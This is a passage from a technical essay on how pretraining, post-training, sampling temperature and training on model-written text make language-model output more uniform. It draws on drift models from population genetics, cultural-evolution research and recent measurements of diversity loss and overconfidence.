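The two answers have the same reward, so A pulls ahead only because the model already produces it more often. If training continues without a penalty until 99% of answers are right, A's lead grows from 2:1 to about 8:1, which is conformity in the strict sense. Practical algorithms adjust these updates, so the real effect may be larger or smaller.

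### A taste for typical text

The rewards themselves can favour common answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people who rate answers prefer text that feels familiar. They model this by adding α ln π₀(y) to the true reward, where π₀ is the base model and α measures the raters' taste for typical text. Putting this into the solution above gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(R(y)/β)

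For answers that are equally good, this is the power rule again, with f = 1 + α/β. The raters' taste has the same effect as lowering the temperature for whole answers to β/(α + β), but post-training builds the effect into the weights, so sampling at T = 1 doesn't undo it.

To estimate α, the researchers compared the helpfulness ratings of answers with their probabilities under two large base models, using 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. The estimates were 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, both clearly above zero. The answers in a pair could still differ in clarity or style, so some of the effect may be a reasonable preference for fluent writing.

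These numbers are also hard to turn into an exponent, so the estimate is much better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. They refer to the average log-probability per token, and in an answer of 100 tokens the choice of one spelling barely changes that average. If the reward had the same scale as the ratings, α = 0.57 and β = 0.1 would give f ≈ 1.06 for that one choice and move "adviser" only from 70% to 71%. With β = 0.01, "adviser" would reach 79%.

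### Where variety disappears

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how much diversity was lost at each stage of post-training for Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 billion parameters. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and calculated how much the answers differed in meaning. The "Think" models learn to reason at length before answering, the "Instruct" models answer directly, and the "RL-Zero" models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

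| Models | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7% | 93% |

The largest loss of variety came from supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same cross-entropy loss function as pretraining. Cross-entropy still favours proportional copying, but the Think models' fine-tuning data came from just two other models. A model that faithfully copies two similar demonstrators will lose most of the variety of the web without being conformist. The Instruct models started from the fine-tuned Think model and trained on answers from more sources, which recovered a median of 40% of the lost variety. The two datasets also differed in other ways, so the number of sources may not be the only reason for the recovery.

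*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) supports this reading. It reports that fine-tuned models can be less or more varied than their target data, and that further fine-tuning can reduce the difference in either case.

Some of the lost variety was mistakes. On grade-school mathematics problems, the base model was right 56% of the time and the final Think model 93%. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 83% of the loss of variety remained on a test of following instructions, but only 38% on a set of programming problems. The Think models' short stories became more alike in meaning, even though their vocabulary became much more varied.

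These measurements show that answers became more similar, not that they moved towards the majority's answer. Karouzos and colleagues also sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6 and a nucleus threshold of 0.95. If the software applies the temperature first, those settings turn a 70/30 split into 80/20 and eliminate any minority answer below about 15%, even in a base model.

The best-known evidence that models give uniform answers has a similar gap. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests and sampled 50 answers to each. In 79% of model-request pairs, the average similarity between answers was above 0.8, on a scale where unrelated answers scored 0.1 to 0.2. Different models also gave similar answers, and two of them produced an identical motto for a self-help page.

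Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that unrelated answers are too easy a comparison. Pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas exceeded 0.8 in 20 to 32% of cases. The original study's pairs did so two to three times as often, so there is still an effect, but it is smaller.

Schaeffer and colleagues also counted ideas directly. When they asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. This is conformity only if people make the comparison less often, and the river is one of the oldest metaphors for time. If 80% of writers used it in that context, the models would be copying in proportion. The researchers tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of them.

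### Confidence before and after

Calibration is a cleaner test because researchers can measure it from the model's probabilities, without any sampling settings. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six base models with their post-trained versions on multiple-choice questions. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 6 percentage points in the base models and 19 in the post-trained ones. Adding the chat template, the standard formatting that marks who is speaking, raised the gap to 22. Post-training raised accuracy by only 3.7 points, and the template added another 1.1.

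Nakkiran and colleagues found the same difference for free-form answers. Unlike the base models, post-trained models weren't reliably calibrated in any response style tested.

An exponent above 1 would produce overconfidence like this. Suppose a base model is right 70% of the time when it gives an answer a probability of 70%. If post-training raises that probability to 95% without making the answer right more often, the model is overconfident by 25 percentage points. But a reward that favours confident-sounding answers could have the same effect, and these tests don't distinguish the two causes.

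### Getting the variety back

Much of the base model's variety seems to remain in the weights after post-training. *Verbalized Sampling* recommends asking a chatbot for several answers, each with a probability, instead of one. In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. The probabilities may not be the important part, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that simply asking for all the answers worked about as well or better.

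Rewording the request helps too. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to work out what most language models would write and then do something different. With these two prompts, the share of the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, but the number of different ideas didn't rise significantly. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use can't solve the problem alone, but they tested only switching off the models' reasoning, which recovered almost none of the lost variety. They didn't test asking for several answers.

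Developers can also change the training objective. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward for good answers that the starting model rarely gives, just enough to make all good answers equally likely. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* instead divides each reward by the model's probability of that outcome, so the model produces each outcome in proportion to its reward.

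Increasing variety can still give the wrong proportions. If "adviser" and "advisor" are equally acceptable, both of these objectives favour a 50/50 split over a 70/30 one. Asking for a list and picking from it at random also gives an even split. Evening out the proportions is useful for finding new ideas but would be anticonformist in a survey of opinions.

### Finding the stage responsible

Suppose a chatbot writes "adviser" in all of 100 answers, although 70% of the writers in its corpus used that spelling and 30% wrote "advisor". Greedy decoding would fully explain this, even if the model had kept the 70/30 split. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 wouldn't, because a model with that split would still write "advisor" about 15 times. If the software samples at T = 1 without truncation, the model's probability of "adviser" must be at least about 97%, and the base model's probabilities can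 then show whether this preference came from pretraining or post-training.

The stages can also favour the majority together, since their exponents multiply. Post-training with f = 2 followed by sampling at T = 0.5 gives f = 4, which turns 70% into 97%, whereas either step alone would give 84.5%.

If a variant as common as "advisor" is missing from a model's output, pretraining is the least likely cause, because cross-entropy penalizes exaggerating the majority and base models are usually well calibrated. Greedy or low-temperature sampling is the first thing to check because it can cause this by itself and is easy to change. If the variant is still missing at T = 1, post-training is the most likely cause, and checkpoints from each stage can show whether it disappeared during fine-tuning, preference training or reinforcement learning.

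Even then, the chatbot may favour "adviser" because raters or teacher models prefer that spelling, rather than because it is common. Testing many pairs of variants would help separate these explanations, since the chatbot should favour a preferred style even where it is the rarer form in the base model.

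## What each kind of copying does over repeated generations of models

Some of what a chatbot writes ends up on web pages, and some of those pages end up in the next model's corpus. In the extreme case, each model learns only from text the previous one wrote. If the first corpus uses "adviser" 70% of the time and "advisor" 30%, how often later models use each spelling depends on chance, copying errors and how strongly each round of copying favours the majority spelling.

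### Drift and fixation

If a model copies its corpus perfectly and samples at a temperature of 1, the number of times it writes "adviser" in n uses of the word is like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The next model copies the resulting share, which becomes the chance of heads for its own tosses. Population geneticists call this process the Wright–Fisher model and call the random changes in the share "drift".

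The expected share of "adviser" stays at 70%, but the actual share varies until a batch contains only one spelling. The other spelling then never comes back, which is called fixation. If "adviser" ends at 100% with probability x and at 0% otherwise, its expected final share is x. That expected share is still 70%, so "adviser" takes over in 70% of lineages and "advisor" in 30%. Someone who looked at one final model and found 100% "adviser" might suspect conformity, although no step favoured the majority.

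Sample size determines how long this takes. After t generations the share has a standard deviation of

√( p(1 − p) [1 − (1 − 1/n)^t] )

and the average time until only one spelling is left is about −2n[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)], which is 1.22n for a 70/30 split.

| Occurrences per generation | Standard deviation after 1 generation | After 10 generations | Average generations to fixation |
|---|---|---|---|
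| 100 | 4.6 points | 14 points | 120 |
| 10,000 | 0.46 points | 1.4 points | 12,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 points | 0.14 points | 1.2 million |

*Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) interprets the loss of diversity in language models as fixation by drift. Drift can explain the loss of rare words. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* proves that refitting word frequencies to a model's own output is exactly the Wright–Fisher process, and gives (1 − p)^M as the probability that a word with frequency p is missing from a batch of M tokens. A one-in-a-million word therefore has a 37% chance of being missing from a million tokens. But drift is almost certainly not the reason if a variant that occurs 10,000 times per generation loses half its share in ten generations.

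Florencia Reali and Thomas Griffiths applied the same model to human language in their 2010 paper *Words as alleles* (an allele is one of the alternative forms of a gene). They proved that a chain of Bayesian learners who pass on the frequencies of competing words behaves like the Wright–Fisher model. This gave them a baseline with no preference for any word, which could by itself reproduce several facts about language change, including the faster disappearance of rare words. The baseline also produced S-shaped curves of a new word's frequency over time, but these differ from S-shaped transmission functions and are not evidence of conformity.

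### Drift in trained models

For a simple enough model, drift predicts the losses almost perfectly. Le trained a model based on counts of word sequences on 30,000 tokens of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, then trained twelve successors, each on 30,000 tokens generated by its predecessor. Of the words outside the thousand most common in the first corpus, 20% remained in the last, as expected from random draws from the word frequencies. When fresh sentences from the book made up a tenth of each corpus, 49% of those words remained, again as predicted.

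Neural networks kept either more or fewer rare words than drift predicts. OPT-125m, sampled at a temperature of 1, still had 59% of its rare words after ten generations, compared with the 33% expected from drift. Every generation started from the same pretrained weights, which probably kept supplying words that the previous corpus had lost. A small transformer that generated text one character at a time kept only 4% after six generations, because it misspelled most rare words in its first generation.

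Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, measured such departures against an exact simulation. Two kinds of network that generate sequences gave some probability to items they had never seen, and lost variety more slowly than drift predicts. A network that draws handwritten digits lost variety faster than drift predicts. It concentrated on its most common kinds of digit and went from thirty kinds to one within fifteen generations. One extra parameter reproduced each result: a mutation rate for the sequence networks and a temperature for the image network.

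A little fresh human text in each generation is enough to preserve most of the diversity that drift would otherwise remove. Diversity here means the chance that two random samples differ. Gilestro shows that if each generation trains on m human samples and a much larger number of inherited ones, diversity settles at about 2m/(2m + 1) of its level in human text. One human sample per generation preserves about two thirds of that level and ten preserve about 95%, however large the inherited batch is. Drift is slower in a larger batch, but the human samples make up a smaller share of it, and the two effects cancel.

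This doesn't contradict Le's result, where 3,000 fresh tokens per generation saved only half of the rare words, because common items dominate this measure of diversity. An item with frequency p has only a 63% chance of appearing among 1/p human samples, so keeping a word that occurs once in 10,000 tokens takes roughly 10,000 human tokens per generation.

### When a majority survives copying errors

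Copying errors pull proportional copying towards an even split, as the first section showed. If each copy has a 10% chance of switching to the other spelling, and n is large enough that we can ignore drift, "adviser" falls from 70% to about 52% in ten generations.

A majority can survive only if something pushes the other way. Let m now be the error rate, and suppose that after the errors each generation applies the power rule with exponent f. If the share is ½ + ε for a small ε, the errors turn it into ½ + (1 − 2m)ε, and the power rule multiplies the remaining distance by f. The majority grows only if

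(1 − 2m) f > 1

With m = 0.1, f must be above 1.25. Sampling at temperature T gives f = 1/T, so the temperature must be below 0.8. At exactly 0.8 the majority still decays, but very slowly, and "adviser" is at 67% after ten generations.

| Temperature | Exponent f | Where 70% "adviser" ends up with 10% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 50%, very slowly |
| 0.77 | 1.3 | 76% |
| 0.67 | 1.5 | 92% |
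| 0.5 | 2 | 98% |

The Boyd–Richerson rule has a similar condition, (1 − 2m)(1 + D/2) > 1. Because D can't exceed 1, copying the majority of three demonstrators preserves a majority only if fewer than one copy in six is wrong.

For a model, "errors" can mean misspellings, wrong guesses about context or the effect of having little data. Suppose a learner mildly expects an even split between two spellings, with a weight equal to one extra observation of each. After seeing "adviser" x times out of n, its estimate is (x + 1)/(n + 2), which is the same as copying with an error rate of 1/(n + 2). The rate is 8% for ten occurrences and 0.01% for ten thousand. The spellings of rare words are therefore more subject to this kind of error, as well as to drift.

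### Accurate populations of inaccurate learners

In a 2002 paper, Henrich and Boyd replied to three anthropologists, Dan Sperber, Scott Atran and Pascal Boyer, who had argued that people reconstruct each other's ideas too inaccurately for copying to explain stable traditions. Henrich and Boyd accepted the inaccuracy for the sake of argument but argued that copying could still keep traditions stable. Even if learners misread each demonstrator 30% of the time, a population can pass on its traditions faithfully when each learner looks at twenty demonstrators and adopts whatever seems most common.

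Having twenty demonstrators reduces mistakes only because the learner adopts the majority reading and the demonstrators' misreadings are assumed to be independent. A learner who copies one of the twenty readings at random makes as many mistakes as a learner with one demonstrator.

Near an even split, following the majority of ten demonstrators corresponds to f = 2.46 in the condition above, or a temperature of about 0.41. With 20% errors, (1 − 2m)f is 1.48, which is above 1, so majorities last. With three demonstrators and the same error rate, it is 0.9, which is below 1, so majorities fade.

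Likelihood training gives a model millions of demonstrators, but it does not train the model to copy the majority form more often than that form appears. If every writer means "adviser" but a fifth of the occurrences are spelled "advisor", the loss is lowest when the model also writes "advisor" a fifth of the time.

Mistakes that cluster in careless text are a partial exception. A model can learn to make them only after careless prompts, so a prompt in edited prose will get fewer of them. The model is still matching frequencies within each context. Correcting mistakes that are scattered at random requires sampling at a low temperature, taking a vote over many answers, or using a filter that can recognize them.

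### What a temperature of 0.8 does on its own

Without errors, sampling at temperature 0.8 multiplies the log-odds by 1.25 every generation. "Adviser" goes from 70% to 74% in the first generation and passes 99% in the eighth. A variant that starts at 51% takes 22 generations to pass 99%. Neither result depends on the sample size, apart from some noise at the start.

Fresh human text works differently here than it does against drift, because its share of the corpus matters and not just the number of human samples. If half of every corpus is human text that uses "adviser" 70% of the time, the corpus as a whole settles at about 75% "adviser". If only a tenth is human, it settles at about 94.5%. A few human samples can't offset the push, which stays equally strong however much text the model writes.

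### Sampling from beliefs or picking the likeliest

Researchers who study language evolution call this kind of chain iterated learning. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) analysed learners who start with a prior (a probability for each possible language), hear some data from the previous learner and update by Bayes' rule. The outcome depends on how each learner chooses a language based on its updated beliefs. If it picks one at random, weighted by those beliefs, then in the long run each language appears in the chain with its prior probability, regardless of the first language or the amount of data each learner hears.

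Learners who pick the likeliest language behave less predictably than samplers, and over generations they can greatly exaggerate the prior or erase its effect. Suppose the prior gives language A 60% and language B 40%. Speakers of A say "a" 90% of the time and "b" 10% of the time, and speakers of B do the reverse. If each learner hears two words, a chain of samplers ends up speaking A 60% of the time. When learners pick the likeliest language, one taught by a speaker of A adopts B only if it hears "b" twice, which has a 1% chance. One taught by a speaker of B has a 19% chance of adopting A, because it does so unless it hears "b" twice. That chain speaks A 95% of the time. If each learner hears only one word, it always picks the language that word favors, and the chain speaks A half the time.

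Maximum likelihood training searches for the weights that make the corpus most probable. Those weights give each word a share of the probability, such as 70% for "adviser". The more probable word is favored beyond its share only later, if the software samples at a low temperature or decodes greedily.

### People often regularize without conforming

People who learn from inconsistent speech tend to make it more consistent, a tendency linguists call regularization. *The cognitive roots of regularization in language* (Ferdinand, Kirby and Smith, 2017) reports an experiment with 512 adults. Some saw an object named ten times with two invented words, in a ratio between 5:5 and 10:0, and then named it ten times themselves. Others learned names for six objects at once, and two more groups watched coloured marbles come out of one or six containers.

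With one container, people's answers matched the frequencies they had seen. With six objects and words, they removed 53% of the variation, and most of them used a single word for a given object nearly every time. But the majority word didn't become more common on average. Of the sets of answers that had become more regular, 26% had shifted towards the minority word.

If 70 of 100 learners always say A and the other 30 always say B, each learner has dropped all variation, but the population still says A 70% of the time. In cultural evolution, this is called proportional copying.

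In some settings, people use the most common form more often than they heard it. Ferdinand and colleagues describe an experiment by Hudson Kam and Newport in which adults heard each noun with its main determiner (a word like "the") 60% of the time. The adults used that determiner about 70% of the time when two others competed with it, and nearly 90% of the time when sixteen did.

Ferdinand and colleagues also asked people to estimate the ratio they had seen. The estimates showed no bias towards regularity, so people seem to have regularized when they spoke rather than when they learned. A language model with accurate probabilities and a low sampling temperature also regularizes when it generates text rather than when it learns, though for a different reason.

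The variation lost in one generation poorly predicted how much would remain after many. Learning two words for one object and learning about six containers of marbles removed similar amounts of variation in one generation, 0.19 and 0.17 bits. When the researchers projected the chains forward, the remaining variation settled at 0.16 bits for the words and 0.43 bits for the marbles. People who had seen only one word for an object almost never produced a second, whereas variation returned more often in marble chains that had lost it.

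### Ten generations of Llama

Guo and colleagues, whose set-up the first section described, found the largest loss of rare constructions. They counted 50 types of construction in text from LLaMA-2-7B. After ten generations without a filter, the rarest quarter of the types kept 32% of their original entropy, and the most common quarter kept 88%. Clefts ("it was Mary who left") and rhetorical questions disappeared early, while simple transitive sentences survived.

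Drift is unlikely to explain most of this. A construction that appeared in only 1% of each generation's 50,000 passages would occur 500 times, and ten rounds of drift would remove about 2% of its expected diversity.

Conformist sampling is an obvious possible cause, because the default settings were a temperature of 0.8 and a nucleus threshold of 0.95. The researchers also ran the chain at two other temperatures. Regularity, the share of verb forms that are regular, such as "walked", was 0.62 at the start.

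| Temperature | Entropy of constructions after 10 generations | Regularity after 10 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.61 bits | 0.92 |
| 0.8 | 3.14 bits | 0.87 |
| 1.0 | 3.52 bits | 0.81 |

Temperature clearly matters, but at 1.0, where it has no sharpening effect, regularity still rose by 0.19, about three quarters of the rise at 0.8. The remaining rise can't be attributed to training alone. Guo and colleagues mention no change to the nucleus threshold for these runs, and if it stayed at 0.95, the software was still deleting unlikely tokens in every generation. Every model also started from the same pretrained weights, so the chain could have been moving towards the pretrained model's biases. The comparison isolates the effect of temperature but doesn't separate the effects of truncation, the base model and imperfect training.

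Some of the changes went against the majority. By the third generation, rare irregular forms such as "wrung" were giving way to regular ones such as "wringed". "Wrung" is by far the more common past tense of "wring", so copying that favoured the majority form of each verb would have protected it. Instead, the common pattern of adding "-ed" spread. This counts as conformity if the variant being copied is the pattern, but not if it is the verb form.

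Word frequencies also don't fit simple majority copying. In natural text, the frequency of the r-th most common word is roughly proportional to 1/r^α, with α near 1. The power rule would multiply α by f, making common words even more dominant, but Guo and colleagues report that α fell from 1.07 to 0.82 while the number of different words halved. This doesn't rule out conformist sampling, because temperature acts on the word probabilities in each context, not on overall frequencies.

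The chain appears to converge on the learner's own biases. The researchers started a second chain from artificial text with perfectly regular grammar. That text initially scored 0.52 on a measure of how systematically sentence structure follows meaning, compared with 0.41 for natural text. After ten generations the scores were 0.33 and 0.31, whereas proportional copying would have kept them apart.

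### Bias that grows, shrinks or reverses

Social bias doesn't always grow in the direction of the majority. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) trained models in chains of twenty generations on tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia. Depending on the political lean of the human posts, the models' lean grew, shrank or reversed. Conformist copying can't reverse a majority between two camps, so the base models' leanings probably played a part. On one dataset of tweets, quality and diversity hardly changed when a sixteenth of the newly added text was synthetic, and the damage levelled off once half was synthetic.

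Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, report more consistent growth. They trained a model with half a billion parameters on short biographies, then for five rounds on its own continuations of them. They measured the gap between men and women in how well the model recognized a person's profession. The gap rose from 13.18 to 19.38, and the differences for nurses and professors moved further in the stereotyped directions. When the model instead wrote new biographies from three examples, the gap peaked at 18.82 and fell back to 13.45 after five rounds.

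The sampling temperature was 0.9, which alone would raise a 70% majority to about 81% in five rounds. A score based on classification can't show whether the associations grew by more or less than that. Perplexity improved over the same rounds, but Proskurina and colleagues measured it on each round's training text, much of which the model had written. It could have improved only because that text became easier to predict.

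Vanmassenhove (2025), in *Losing our Tail, Again*, recalls an experiment in which machine translation systems preferred the masculine "président" when translating "president" into French. After repeated training, the feminine plural "présidentes" disappeared.

### Selection among traits

A variant can also be a trait of a model, such as a habit of admitting uncertainty. Suppose that 1% of answers have this trait, and that people are twice as likely to publish an answer that has it as one that doesn't. Under proportional copying, the odds that an answer has the trait double every generation, so most answers have it after seven.

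At a temperature of 0.8, the same trait dies out. Each generation multiplies its log-odds by 1.25, which pushes a rare trait down, and then adds ln 2. At 1% the push down is larger, and after seven generations only about one answer in 95,000 has the trait. In general, if selection multiplies the odds by s, a trait spreads only when its odds start above

s^(−1/(f − 1))

| Exponent f | Temperature | Share needed for a trait that doubles its odds |
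|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | any |
| 1.1 | 0.91 | 0.1% |
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 5.9% |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 20% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 33% |

Conformity is more useful once a good trait is common. With 10% copying errors and the same twofold selection, proportional copying keeps the trait at about 90% of the published text, and sampling at a temperature of 0.8 raises that to 95%. Without selection, the trait would fall to 50% under proportional copying.

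Copying errors can help a better variant get started. If one copy in ten flips at random to the other variant, errors alone bring the better one to 10%, above the 5.9% it needs, so it spreads even if it starts at zero. Henrich and Boyd found that a variant whose users were twice as successful spread readily in a population with both high error rates and a conformist bias. Errors can help in this way when the variants are two spellings, but a new improvement is unlikely to appear by accident in a tenth of all copies.

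Selection between families of models also needs differences that last. Suppose one family shows a trait in 10% of its answers and another in 30%. Proportional copying preserves both figures, so developers could go on choosing between the families. With conformist copying at a temperature of 0.8, the figures would fall to 0.1% and 7% after five generations, and the trait would be nearly gone from both after ten. If the second family had started at 60%, it would have moved towards 100% instead. Conformist copying therefore eventually erases the difference between two families that start on the same side of 50%, but widens it if they start on opposite sides.

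What people select for matters as much as how models copy. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, keeping the passages that scored best on comprehension tests left 4.28 bits of construction entropy, compared with 3.14 when they kept everything. In Le's experiment, a filter that kept the most probable text, judged by other text from the same book, had the opposite effect. It left 2% of the rare words, while keeping a random half of the text left 20%. A filter that favoured rare words left 56%, but the resulting models predicted human text worse than models trained without a filter.

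Facts that change are a particularly hard case. When a person moves, nearly all existing text names the old city, so the right answer starts as a rare variant. In Le's world of fictional people, the faster the facts changed, the less accurate the models were and the more often they gave outdated answers. Models that inherited their predecessor's weights remembered more when nothing changed, but gave more outdated answers when the facts did change. Proportional copying would produce the new city as often as it appears in each new corpus, whereas conformist copying would produce it less often than that until most of the text named it.
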